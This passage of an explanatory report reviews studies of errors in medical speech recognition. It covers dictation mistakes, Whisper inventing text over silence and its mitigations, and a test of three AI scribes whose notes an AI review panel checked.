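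The Joint Commission also cites a 2016 study of emergency department notes by Goss, Zhou and Weiner. They took a random sample of 100 notes that senior emergency physicians had dictated with speech recognition in the first half of 2012. Two emergency physicians independently looked for errors and found 128, judging 19 of them critical. Of the 100 notes, 71 had at least one error and 15 had at least one critical error. More than half of the errors came from unclear pronunciation.

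These notes had about as many errors each as the signed notes that Zhou and colleagues studied (1.3 compared with 1.5), but about twice the share had a serious error (15% compared with 7.8%). The lack of a transcriptionist might explain the higher share, but the two studies also used different definitions, hospitals and kinds of note. If the emergency physicians had the text but no recordings, they would also have missed any error that read naturally.

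*Evaluating the Efficiency and Safety of Speech Recognition* (Hodgson, Magrabi and Coiera, 2018) reports a controlled experiment comparing speech with typing. Thirty-five emergency doctors in Sydney each did four standard tasks in a commercial record system, two with keyboard and mouse and two with speech recognition, in random order. In the simple task, they assigned themselves to a patient and recorded an assessment. In the complex one, they looked up a blood glucose reading, added a diagnosis and an order, and wrote a discharge note.

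Speech recognition performed poorly in a first experiment in 2015. Before repeating the experiment in 2016, the researchers installed newer software, made the voice commands more reliable and improved the connection between the two systems.

| Errors, excluding typographical ones | Keyboard and mouse | Speech recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, all | 32 | 138 |
| 2015, could cause major harm | 13 | 50 |
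| 2016, all | 26 | 137 |
| 2016, could cause major harm | 9 | 43 |

The improvements made almost no difference to these totals. In 2016, doctors made about five times as many errors with speech recognition as with the keyboard. They also took 17% longer on the complex task, but were equally fast on the simple one.

However, many of these errors had little to do with misheard words. The researchers attributed 98 of the 137 speech errors in 2016 at least partly to the technology and the way the systems worked together. In the first experiment, some voice commands had led to the wrong place and some data had been entered in the wrong field. In 2016, speech produced more potentially major errors than the keyboard only in the simple task, where there were 35 by speech and one by keyboard. In the complex task there were eight of each. Since 35 doctors took part, a single fault that nearly all of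 them met may explain much of the difference. The experiment is good evidence against operating a record system by voice with the software of 2016, but weaker evidence against dictating a paragraph and reading it through.

More recent evidence is mixed. ECRI cites a study in which clinicians who dictated were faster and made fewer errors than those who typed. But ECRI also describes a recent near miss in which a doctor ordered procarbazine, a chemotherapy drug, for a patient with no history of cancer. A pharmacist called to ask why, and the doctor said he had meant prochlorperazine, a drug for nausea. After he spoke the name, the software had offered him a list of drugs, and he had picked the wrong one. The pharmacist had not known that the hospital had begun to accept dictated orders.

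Some clinicians respond to such risks by adding a disclaimer to the note. The Joint Commission quotes one that tells readers to "recognize, using context, where substitutions have occurred". This leaves the next clinician to find the errors without knowing what the speaker said.

### Software as a proofreader

An ordinary spellchecker is little help, because speech recognition software writes only words that are in its dictionary. In one example from Zhou's report, the note for a patient with bipolar disorder said "She is on lasix", a diuretic, when it should have said lithium. A reader can spot the error only from the rest of the note.

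Zhou's team therefore trained a program on 137,247 office notes to learn which four-word sequences were usual, so that it could flag unlikely sentences. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors found, was 81%. But the team tested it on 598 sentences, about half of which contained an error. Errors are much rarer in real notes, so a larger share of its flags would be false alarms.

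Most of the recent work uses radiology reports, which radiologists often dictate. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (2026), a review of earlier studies, lists confusion of left and right among the most common recognition errors in radiology. Language models can find some of these errors. *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports* (2025) prompted four models to look for words that speech recognition might have confused, wrong numbers and units, and mismatches between the detailed findings and the summary at the end. A model can flag a report that mentions the left kidney in the findings and the right kidney in the summary, but it can't detect the error from the text if both sections name the wrong kidney.

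Automatic checkers do well in tests with many errors. *RadCLARE* (2025) describes a program trained on 1.4 million Chinese radiology reports. The program found 437 of the 506 errors that experts had marked in 1,000 reports, and 88% of its flags were correct. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026) compared radiologists with DeepSeek-R1, a language model from China that dates from early 2025. After seeing a few examples, the model found 84% of the errors, while two radiology residents found 52% and 53%. More senior radiologists found between 69% and 94%, and their differences from the model could have been due to chance. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 64 errors.

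When errors are rare, a smaller share of a checker's flags are correct. Suppose a checker catches 85% of faulty reports and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If 500 of 1,000 reports are faulty, it flags 425 of them and 25 sound ones, so 94% of its flags are correct. If only 15 are faulty, it flags about 13 of them and 49 sound ones, so about 21% of its flags are correct.

*Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (2026) describes a test of a language model on 1,000 reports from an American hospital database. With a single prompt, the model flagged 192 reports for a person to check, and only about 12 of the flags were correct. The researchers then added one step to extract the relevant parts of each report and another to reject false alarms. With these steps, the model flagged 88 reports, about 14 of them correctly, and the cost of running it fell from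 $9.72 to $5.57 per 1,000 reports.

Even then, reviewers would find nothing wrong in five out of six flagged reports. That may be acceptable if a flag takes seconds to dismiss. But *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (2026) notes that senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals already average more than 100 report reviews a day, and they may stop reading flags that are usually wrong.

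A checker that reads only the text could have flagged an 80-unit dose of insulin, because the number itself was suspicious. It would have had little reason to flag the oxycodone order, which looked as normal as the wrong aspirin dose in the surgical readings.

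## Whisper: a speech model that writes sentences over silence

Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022, can write a whole sentence where nobody spoke. Dictation errors, by contrast, usually start with something the clinician said, such as a drug name that the software replaced with another. AI scribes draft their notes from transcripts, so a sentence that nobody spoke can reach the record even if the drafting model adds nothing.

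Whisper is accurate on ordinary speech and remains very widely used. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that developers download the large-v3 version about 4.6 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, compared with 568,000 for its nearest open rival. Whisper covers 99 languages, and its licence lets companies build commercial products on it.

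### How Whisper turns sound into text

Whisper processes a recording in 30-second windows and pads anything shorter with silence. Its encoder converts the sound in each window into a series of numbers, and its decoder then writes the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the decoder uses those numbers and the text it has already written to give every possible token a probability, and it normally picks the likeliest. It stops when the likeliest token is a marker for the end of the text. In a long recording, the text of one window can serve as context for the next, so an invented sentence may influence what follows.

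When someone speaks clearly, the sound largely determines the next word. If a window of audio contains only room noise, the decoder has almost no information except which words usually follow which, so it tends to write a likely sentence. It should stop at once, but Whisper's training included few examples of that.

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, with text that nobody had checked by hand. Some of that text probably came from video subtitles, which can run over music or a silent closing shot. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper large-v3 on sounds without speech and collected the output. "Thank you" made up 25% of the hallucinations and "thanks for watching" another 10%. Others were subtitle credits, such as "subtitles by the amara org community".

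Whisper's standard program checks its own output with three numbers:

- The no-speech probability is the model's estimate that the window contains no speech.
- The average log-probability measures how confident the model was in the tokens it wrote. A value of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37%.
- The compression ratio shows how far a file-compression program can shrink the text. Repetitive text shrinks a lot, so a high ratio suggests that the model is stuck in a loop.

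If the text for a window of audio is too repetitive or the model's confidence in it is too low, Whisper transcribes the window again with more randomness. It discards a window as silent only if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability is also below −1. A window with a no-speech probability of 0.9 therefore keeps its text if the model was confident in the words. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) note in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that Whisper often invents text with high confidence and a low no-speech probability, so neither condition for discarding the window is met.

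### The AphasiaBank study

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) was the first large independent count of these inventions. It used recordings from AphasiaBank, an archive of interviews with people who have aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke) and with a control group. The interviewees retold fairy tales, described pictures or talked about their lives. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of the recordings into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran them through OpenAI's transcription service in April and May 2023.

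To find invented text, the researchers compared the two runs, since spoken words should come out much the same each time while invented text tends to change. In one segment the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The April transcript added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", and the May transcript described dipping sticks in egg wash. A program picked out segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and ran longer than the correct version. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true figure was probably higher, because this method misses any invention that comes out the same both times.

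Across the two runs, the 187 segments produced 312 transcripts with invented text, and the researchers classed 38% of these as harmful. The largest group (19%) involved violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes. Another 13% invented names, relationships or health details. For example, after a speaker mentioned a rescuer arriving, Whisper added "an unfortunate arrival of at least one worker who sustained critical shock". The remaining group (8%) imitated video presenters or pointed to websites.

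These categories don't match clinical significance. "Thank you for watching" counted as harmful because it suggests a false source, but a clinician would probably delete it on sight. An invented health detail is more dangerous because it looks as if it belongs in the record.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia (92 of 5,335) and 1.2% of those from the control group (95 of 7,805). The gap remained when the researchers compared speakers of similar age, sex and education. People with aphasia pause more, and 41% of the audio in their segments contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group. Each extra second without a voice raised the odds of invented text by about 7%.

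Pauses do not seem to explain the whole gap. After the researchers adjusted for pauses, the odds were still about 1.9 times as high for speakers with aphasia. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that other people who speak haltingly, including the very old and those speaking a second language, may face the same problem, but they did not test this.

When the researchers reran the 187 segments in December 2023, Whisper still invented text in only 12, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. They credit an update a few weeks earlier that made Whisper skip silent stretches. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI invented no text on the same segments, but the comparison favoured them because the researchers had chosen the segments for Whisper's failures.

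### Whisper in the hospital

In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that hospitals were using Whisper to transcribe consultations, although OpenAI had advised against using it in "high-risk domains". The article, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), focused on Nabla, a French and American company that had adapted a version of Whisper to medical language for its AI scribe. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the scribe, including Children's Hospital Los Angeles, and Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million visits. Schellmann was also one of the researchers on the AphasiaBank study.

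Nobody could check those transcripts against what people had said, because Nabla's tool erased the original audio for what the company called "data safety reasons". William Saunders, an engineer who had left OpenAI that February, told the reporters, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was continually working to reduce hallucinations and appreciated the researchers' findings.

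Burke and Schellmann did not identify a patient who had been harmed, and such a case would have been hard to find because the recordings had been deleted. They did collect accounts from people who had used Whisper on long recordings. A University of Michigan researcher found invented text in eight of every ten public meeting transcripts he inspected, and a developer found it in nearly all of his 26,000 transcripts. Nobody audited these counts, but they suggest that most transcripts of long recordings can contain invented text even when the rate per segment is low.

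Nabla (2024) replied in a blog post two days later. It had spent three years and $5 million building a hand-annotated set of 7,000 hours of medical conversations to train its own version of the model. The product drafted a note instead of copying the transcript into the record. It split the draft into single facts, and a language model checked each one against the transcript and the system's information about the patient. Clinicians could store the audio of a visit if their employer allowed it and the patient consented, but Nabla argued that storing every recording by default would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved.

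The fact check can catch something the drafting model made up, but a sentence that Whisper invented would pass because it is already in the transcript. Nabla also wrote that it had processed 9 million encounters and had direct feedback from nearly 10,000 physicians, and that "hallucination has never been reported as a significant issue". This is weak evidence, because the physicians generally had no recording to compare with the note. They would probably remember the visit well enough to notice a bizarre sentence, but they might miss a plausible invented symptom.

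*Assessing the reliability of Nabla's speech-to-text engine* (Nabla, 2024), published two days later, reports the results of running the 187 AphasiaBank segments through Nabla's model. Reviewers checked the output three times and found no inventions. Nabla's model therefore did not share these particular failures, but the five rival services had also produced none, and Whisper itself had already fallen to 12. Even for a random sample, zero in 187 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%, which is higher than the 1.4% that Koenecke and colleagues found for Whisper.

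### Measuring text over silence and noise

Invented text is easiest to count in recordings without speech, because any text the model produces there is invented. Several teams have done this with large-v3 and found very different rates.

| Study | Audio | Clips with text |
|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 clips of mixed sounds, noise and silence | 40.3% |
| Zolkepli | 42 clips of room tone | 61.9% |
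| Zolkepli | 1,168 clips of non-speech sounds | 89.9% |
| *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* | 8,732 clips of city sounds | 76.1% |
| Aparin and colleagues | The same 8,732 clips | 96.0% |

The last two rows use the same model and audio but different filters. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts* discarded a clip's text whenever the no-speech probability was above 0.6. Aparin and colleagues discarded it only if the model's confidence was also low, so their filter kept more text.

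The measured rate also depends on what counts as text. Zolkepli's figures in the table count only outputs that contain words. If a lone full stop also counts, large-v3 produced text on every silent, musical or noisy clip. Barański and colleagues ignored outputs made up only of punctuation or symbols.

Clip length also has a large effect. Barański and colleagues cut or extended the same 200 recordings to different lengths. Whisper wrote text for 52% of them at 1 second, 12% at 10 seconds, 27% at 20 seconds and 62% at 30 seconds. The same sound often produced different text at different lengths.

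Another of their experiments is closer to a consultation, which has gaps in speech while a doctor types or listens to a patient's chest. They took 80 short speech recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly and added other sounds before or after the speech. One second of added sound produced repeated text or a known stock phrase in 0.3% of cases, ten seconds in 12% and 30 seconds in 45%. The recordings averaged ten seconds, so adding 30 more can fill most of a window with noise. Replacing the sounds with silence lowered the overall rate only from 21% to 17%.

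Zolkepli also searched ordinary collections of recordings for obvious failures, meaning words transcribed where a speech detector found no speech, or a token repeated six or more times. Large-v3 failed on 55% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube audio with heavy background noise. It failed on 2.9% of clips from meetings recorded with distant microphones, 0.4% of clips from conference calls and 0.05% of clips from parliamentary speeches. Clinic recordings are probably most like the meeting recordings.

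None of these figures is a rate per consultation. A 15-minute visit contains 90 ten-second stretches, and applying the AphasiaBank rate of 1.4% to each would give about 1.3 inventions per visit. That estimate may not hold for a scribe, which may process a continuous recording, whereas Koenecke and colleagues sent Whisper one sentence at a time. Inventions also cluster in long gaps, OpenAI has since updated the software, and a scribe company may have retrained the model or removed the silences first. Finding the rate for a particular product would require comparing its transcripts with recordings of real visits.

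### Removing the inventions, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to remove silence before transcription. A voice activity detector, a small program, marks which parts of a recording contain speech so that Whisper transcribes only those parts. In Healthcare Brew's *OpenAI’s transcription tool Whisper makes up words patients have never said*, Koenecke similarly recommends trimming silences from the start and end of a file, which she says could help because they seemed to trigger invented text.

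*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts* compares several remedies on the same audio. The table shows how often transcripts of three collections of non-speech sounds still contained text, and how each remedy affected the transcription of audiobook recordings.

| Remedy for large-v3 | Non-speech clips with text | WER on read speech | Real speech rejected as silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the standard filter | 47.2% | 4.1% | 0.04% |
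| Lower no-speech threshold (0.5) | 46.0% | 4.2% | 0.1% |
| Voice activity detector | 5.2% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Editing the decoder's internal state when silence seems likely | 4.1% | 6.2% | 2.9% |
| Editing it for all audio | 0.9% | 13.0% | 10.5% |

The 47.2% average may be too low. It covers three collections, and for one of them the paper gives the same rate, 21.35%, for the small and large Whisper models, which may be a copying error. A higher starting rate would make the successful remedies look even more effective.

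The voice activity detector has the best balance, but the researchers measured its drawbacks on clearly read audiobooks. A detector could also remove a patient's faint "mm-hm", and these results don't show how often that would happen. In tests by Barański and colleagues, the Silero detector reduced the share of recordings with detected inventions from 21.3% to 0.2%, while an older detector, WebRTC, reduced it only to 12.5%.

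One method edits Whisper's internal state during transcription. The researchers compared non-speech clips on which Whisper wrote text with those on which it correctly wrote nothing, found the directions in which the decoder's activations differed, and subtracted the components along those directions. This raised the no-speech probability, so the standard filter rejected more silence but also some speech. In a clinic, each rejected speech segment would be an omission, which is hard to spot at sign-off. The researchers suggest flagging uncertain segments for a person to check instead of deleting them.

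A blocklist deletes phrases that Whisper is known to invent. It works poorly on its own because the most common inventions are also things people say. Barański and colleagues had to leave "thank you" off their list. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts*, a blocklist still left text in an average of about 44% of clips. Zolkepli found that 54% of what large-v3 wrote on clips without speech exactly matched a phrase on a list of known inventions, but so did roughly 20% of its output on clips with speech. A blocklist is therefore much safer when another program has already established that nobody was speaking. In a doctor's dictation, deleting "subtitles by" and whatever follows it carries little risk, but no blocklist would contain an invented symptom.

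### Quiet models that miss real speech

Some developers have retrained Whisper on recordings without speech, paired with empty transcripts. Zolkepli tested a Malay version trained this way. It wrote words for 16.7% of the silent clips and 9.3% of the non-speech sounds, the lowest rates of the five models tested.

To see whether the model had learned to recognise silence or simply to write less, Zolkepli also used synthetic voices to speak phrases that Whisper often invents, such as "thank you for watching", which a model should transcribe when somebody really says them. The Malay version recovered 41.1% of these phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3 and 68.0% for the "turbo" version its developers had started from. It also wrote nothing on 58% of clips in which the speaker repeated a word or phrase. Many of the test phrases were only two or three words long, and patients often answer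 a doctor in a few words. A clinic that tested this model only on silence would choose it and then lose some of those answers.

Zolkepli therefore retrained large-v3 on both recordings without speech and the same stock phrases spoken aloud. The experiment compared 33 pairs of models. The two models in each pair had the same training settings, but only one was trained on the spoken phrases. In 31 pairs, adding the phrases reduced invented words on real recordings without speech, and in 32 pairs it increased the share of spoken phrases that the model recovered.

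| | Original large-v3 | Best retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Silent clips with words | 61.9% | 2.4% |
| Real recordings without speech, with words | 99.9% | 47.8% |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| WER on English read speech | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| Average character error rate, 58 languages | 30.5% | 39.8% |

The improvement is large, but the figures for the best version are probably somewhat optimistic, because Zolkepli chose it from 66 trained models by their scores on these tests. The 2.4% is one clip out of 42. The 99.9% is a poor guide to ordinary use, since most of those recordings were included in the test because Whisper had failed on them. The consistent results across the pairs are better evidence. Every retrained version was worse than the original across the 58 languages, which matters to a clinic whose patients speak several of them.

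Changing the encoder's internal numbers also makes transcription less accurate. Aparin and colleagues used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break these numbers into thousands of separate features. They then shifted the ten features most closely linked to invented text away from it, a technique called steering. On nearly 27,000 non-speech clips, the share with text fell from 86.9% to 27.3%. However, the WER on clean English speech rose from 2.1% to 3.7%, and the character error rate on one set of Chinese recordings rose from 9% to 60%. The researchers think the autoencoder had not learned from Chinese speech. A hospital that tested the steered model only in English would miss the increase in Chinese errors.

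Many of these protections are separate from the model. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a popular program for running AI models on servers, doesn't offer Whisper's thresholds for silence, confidence and repetition. Two products can both use large-v3, one with all of the protections and the other with none, so a clinic can learn little from the model's name about how often a product invents text.

### Speech models released since Whisper

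Some newer models handle silence and noise much better, according to their developers. OpenAI says that a transcription model it released in December 2025 produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than the second version of Whisper on background noise and audio with silent intervals. The test was internal, and OpenAI doesn't give the rate that remained. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Migrating from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe*, explains how to move existing software to a later model, but a clinic can't assume its supplier has done so.

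Rankings by word error rate can miss text that a model writes during a pause. The Decoder's *GPT-Transcribe improves on its predecessor but can't catch ElevenLabs, Google or Mistral* ranks ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 first, with an error rate of 2.3%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro second, at 2.9%.

Other companies' models invent text on real speech too. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia models on English-language company earnings calls with speakers from 27 countries. From 57,390 segments, they selected the 3,611 on which the models disagreed most. People then listened to the audio and marked any text that did not correspond to its sounds. Whisper large-v3 had invented text in 23.8% of the selected segments, and Nvidia's Canary and Parakeet in nearly 34% each.

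The researchers chose difficult segments on purpose, so these percentages are far above the rates in ordinary use. Even so, the errors in these segments alone mean that large-v3 invented or wrongly repeated text in at least 1.5% of all 57,390 segments, and Canary and Parakeet in at least 2.1% each. Large-v3 and Parakeet mostly made minor additions, such as "okay" or "you know", but a language model judged that more than a quarter of their errors seriously distorted the meaning. For Canary, the share was more than 38%. Because these segments contain speech, a voice activity detector would not have prevented most of the errors.

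Many newer systems are general chatbot models that also accept sound. Developers don't always build them for transcription, and researchers usually test them by asking questions. *HalluAudio* (2026) played eleven models a clip of white noise and asked what the speaker said. GPT-4o Audio answered with a sentence about a crisis in higher education, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with "She asked if I had seen the movie". Two smaller models thanked viewers or asked them to subscribe, as Whisper does. Only one model described the clip as white noise. This was a single example, and the question implied that someone was speaking, so it shows that the failure exists but not how common it is.

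*MISHAP-Bench* (2026) tested ten such models on 12,000 questions about recordings. Even Gemini 3.7 Flash gave answers the audio didn't support in 36.5% of cases. All ten did worst on music and best on speech. Answering questions is a different task from transcription, so a scribe built on one of these models might have a different rate.

*Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports that two open models, Voxtral-3B and Qwen2-Audio, rarely invented text when transcribing recordings from the European Parliament. On a noisier set of telephone conversations, up to 20% of outputs contained invented text. Clinics that offer telephone appointments should therefore test a transcription product on telephone audio.

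### Finding invented text afterwards

If a transcript has a timestamp for each phrase, a program can flag any text that falls where a voice activity detector found no speech. Zolkepli used this method to collect examples of invented text without human listeners. It works best for text in the middle of a long pause. Invented text that directly follows real speech is harder to isolate, and if the detector misses a quiet voice, the program will flag words that were actually spoken.

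Detecting invented text from the transcript alone is much less reliable. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of finding text that large-v3 invented in the earnings calls. The table gives F1 scores, which fall when a method misses invented text or raises false alarms.

| What the checker used | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Whisper's own confidence, repetition and no-speech numbers | 23.6% |
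| A language model reading only the transcript | 32.8% |
| Statistics about the transcript, such as its speed and how unusual the wording is | 37.7% |
| The decoder's internal numbers | 62.1% |

The language model did better, at 58.7%, when it could compare the transcript with a correct version, but a clinic doesn't have one.

The best detector in the table found two thirds of the inventions, and 58% of its flags were correct. The test used difficult segments, more than a fifth of which contained an invention, so the share of correct flags would be lower in ordinary recordings. Jasiński and colleagues found that most of the inventions that all their main methods missed were single short words such as "was" or "the". *Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports that a simple program could usually tell a speech model's good transcripts from its very poor ones using the model's internal numbers, with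 84% accuracy on one set of recordings.

Such a program needs access to the running model, which a clinic that buys a finished product normally won't have. The comparison with a voice activity detector needs only the audio and a timestamped transcript. A product that deletes the recording after each visit could still run this check first and keep the flagged passages for the clinician to review.

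## AI scribes: three products tested on the same 142 consultations

A scribe can transcribe every word correctly and still produce an unfaithful note, because a language model then has to write the note from the transcript. It usually uses the SOAP format, which has sections for what the patient reports (subjective), what the clinician finds (objective), the assessment and the plan. The model works mainly from the transcript, as *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) points out, so it inherits any errors there and can add its own.

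People in a consultation change their minds, mention things in passing and discuss options they don't take. Even with a correct transcript, the model has to determine whether the clinician ordered a test or only suggested it, whether the patient reported a symptom or the clinician saw it, and which details to leave out of the note.

Transcription and drafting can fail separately. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, tested six scribes on recordings of four simulated primary care visits. Some wrote excellent notes from slightly faulty transcripts, and some did the reverse. None was consistently free of errors. In an orthopaedic office described in *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, physicians marked down six of 68 AI notes for critical inaccuracies. Five of the six included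 background words or fragments of conversation. One contained several repetitions of a three-word phrase that nobody had spoken.

### How Fox and colleagues counted

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C, on the same 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were British primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors, and 45 were simulated American outpatient visits. The researchers wrote the other 40, including 30 in which they planted details that scribes tend to get wrong. Scribes B and C took audio and produced one note per consultation. Scribe A took the written transcript and produced two, each with a different template. Scribes A and B have no notes for one consultation, so there were 565 notes in total.

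The researchers work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI and benefits if buyers decide they need to test their scribes. However, they used none of Composo's products in the study, and they published their prompts and all their findings. They did not name the scribes or release the notes, citing the products' terms of service, so outsiders can't check the figures for each product.

AI models did nearly all the counting. Claude Opus 5 checked each note twelve times, looking for one particular kind of error in each of eleven passes and for any other errors in the remaining one. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then compared each of these with the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject any they had a defensible reason to reject. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided. The models upheld 618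 candidates, about one in ten. Because several of these can describe the same mistake, Fox and colleagues estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors.

Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) contained at least one upheld error. The rate was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C. The products can't be ranked on these figures, because Scribe A did not have to recognise speech. Scribe A also wrote half of the notes, which lowers the overall rate. Weighting the scribes equally would raise it to about 35%. The rate was 43.4% for the British consultations, 28.3% for the American ones and 17% for the researchers' own scripts, so the planted details did not inflate the total.

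Scribe A's result is the clearest evidence that the drafting step causes errors on its own. No speech recognition was involved, yet one note in five contained an error that the panel confirmed. Jiang and colleagues had done the opposite experiment, keeping the drafting model the same and varying the noise in the recording.

None of the scribes was connected to a patient record, which in many clinics would supply the patient's name and sex. Excluding the invented identities lowers the share of notes with an upheld error from 31.3% to 27.3%, and excluding the invented dates as well lowers it to 24.8%. The share for scribes connected to a record could differ, because a record might not prevent every error of these two kinds and might prevent some others.

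### What the scribes got wrong

The researchers grouped the upheld findings by similarity. The table shows the five largest groups and one small group that did not fit any published category of scribe error.

| Failure | Findings | Distinct errors (estimate) | Consultations | Scribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medicines missing or wrong | 111 | 47 | 33 | A, B, C |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | A, B, C |
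| Working diagnosis left out | 53 | 32 | 22 | A |
| Vague timing turned into a calendar date | 44 | 20 | 17 | B, C |
| History written up as a physical examination | 42 | 13 | 10 | B, C |
| Retracted treatment recorded as given | 11 | 2 | 1 | A, B |

Many errors in the largest group would have been hard to spot. One clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and Scribe B wrote "500mg up to four times daily", half the maximum dose. Scribe C replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug. It also changed Cetraben, a moisturising cream, to cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. The two names sound alike, so the error may have begun in speech recognition, much as Rapamune became Verapamil in a dictated note.

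In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and Scribe B recorded an aspirin allergy. A clinician who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

The scribes filled gaps in the patient's identity in the same way. Where a name was inaudible, Scribe C called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. A man who had introduced himself as John Smith was recorded as "a 32-year-old woman". Connecting the scribes to patient records would probably have prevented both errors, but it would not have supplied the answer to the allergy question. Fox and colleagues did not count how often a scribe marked something as unknown instead of guessing, so they can't say how typical the guesses are.

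Scribes B and C recorded examination findings for some telephone consultations, where a physical examination was impossible. During one call the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. Scribe C's note still had an examination section describing the rash. The description could only have come from the patient, but the next clinician would take it as something a colleague had seen. The researchers found this error in ten consultations. They give no rate because they did not have a reliable list of which other consultations were remote.

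The SOAP format may encourage the mistake because it has a section for findings even when there are none. Another note listed a temperature the patient had taken at home among the clinic's measurements, and recorded it as 13.7°C instead of 37°C.

Scribe A often left out the diagnosis. In one consultation, a clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included only the advice and not the diagnosis. These omissions make up 53 of Scribe A's 128 findings and occur with both of its templates, which suggests a fault in how the product structures its notes. The diagnoses were in the transcripts, so the errors arose in summarising.

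Scribes also described plans as completed actions. Scribe C recorded an electrocardiogram as done when the clinician was still arranging it with reception. In another consultation, the note listed two antibiotics as prescribed when the clinician had offered a choice between them. Two groups of such errors, both smaller than the five in the table, contain 46 findings. The researchers' grading model rated 44 of them critical, meaning they could plausibly change care or safety.

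The retracted treatment was a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still. The clinician proposed one, then immediately said "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A wrote that the spica had been applied. A program that only checked whether each term in the note occurred in the transcript would have missed this error. All 11 findings come from this one consultation, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often.

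The invented dates are less serious errors. When a patient said the pain "started yesterday", Scribe C wrote 9 August 2026 because it counted back from the day the researchers ran the test. In a clinic, the same calculation would usually give the right date. The panel rated only two of these 44 findings as highly important.

### How the instruction changes the count

Fox and colleagues then tested how much their result depended on the review standard. They gave 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, back to Claude Opus 5 with the same evidence and settings but a more lenient instruction.

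Under the original, strict instruction, the reviewer must reject a candidate if it is a paraphrase, a documentation convention, a justified clinical inference or clinically immaterial, or if there is doubt. Under the lenient instruction, the reviewer must judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the text corrected before it enters the record, "even if it is minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation ...".

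| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Share upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 121 | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 230 | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 134 | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 1,023 | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing only the instruction raised the share of candidate errors that Claude Opus 5 upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. Under the lenient instruction, it upheld all 134 errors that the panel had upheld and 889 others. Notes in the sample had an average of 11 candidates each, so a reviewer who accepts most candidates will flag almost every note.

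The number of notes flagged also depended on the model. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged more than half of the notes, twice as many as Claude Opus 5. Adding a second model and a tiebreak to Claude Opus 5 made almost no difference.

The standard also affects comparisons between products. Under the strict instruction, the share of candidates upheld was 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the lenient instruction, it was only 1.2 times as high, and Scribes B and C swapped ranks. A buyer who compares two suppliers' error rates without knowing how each company counted errors could easily choose the wrong product.

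Two clinicians checked samples of the panel's work without knowing which candidates it had upheld. One, an author of the study, agreed with 20 of the 21 upheld errors in their sample. The other, who had no part in the study, agreed with all 12 in theirs. But the two clinicians also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be real errors. Those 13 came from a pool of 1,697 candidates that the panel had rated highly important but rejected. If all 1,697 were real errors, the total would be nearly four times as high.

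The clinicians may have been too ready to agree, though. Between them they judged 46 items and called only one wrong. The samples included no deliberately false candidates to test whether the clinicians could reject one. The 31.3% figure therefore probably underestimates the errors a clinician would want to correct, but nobody has established by how much.

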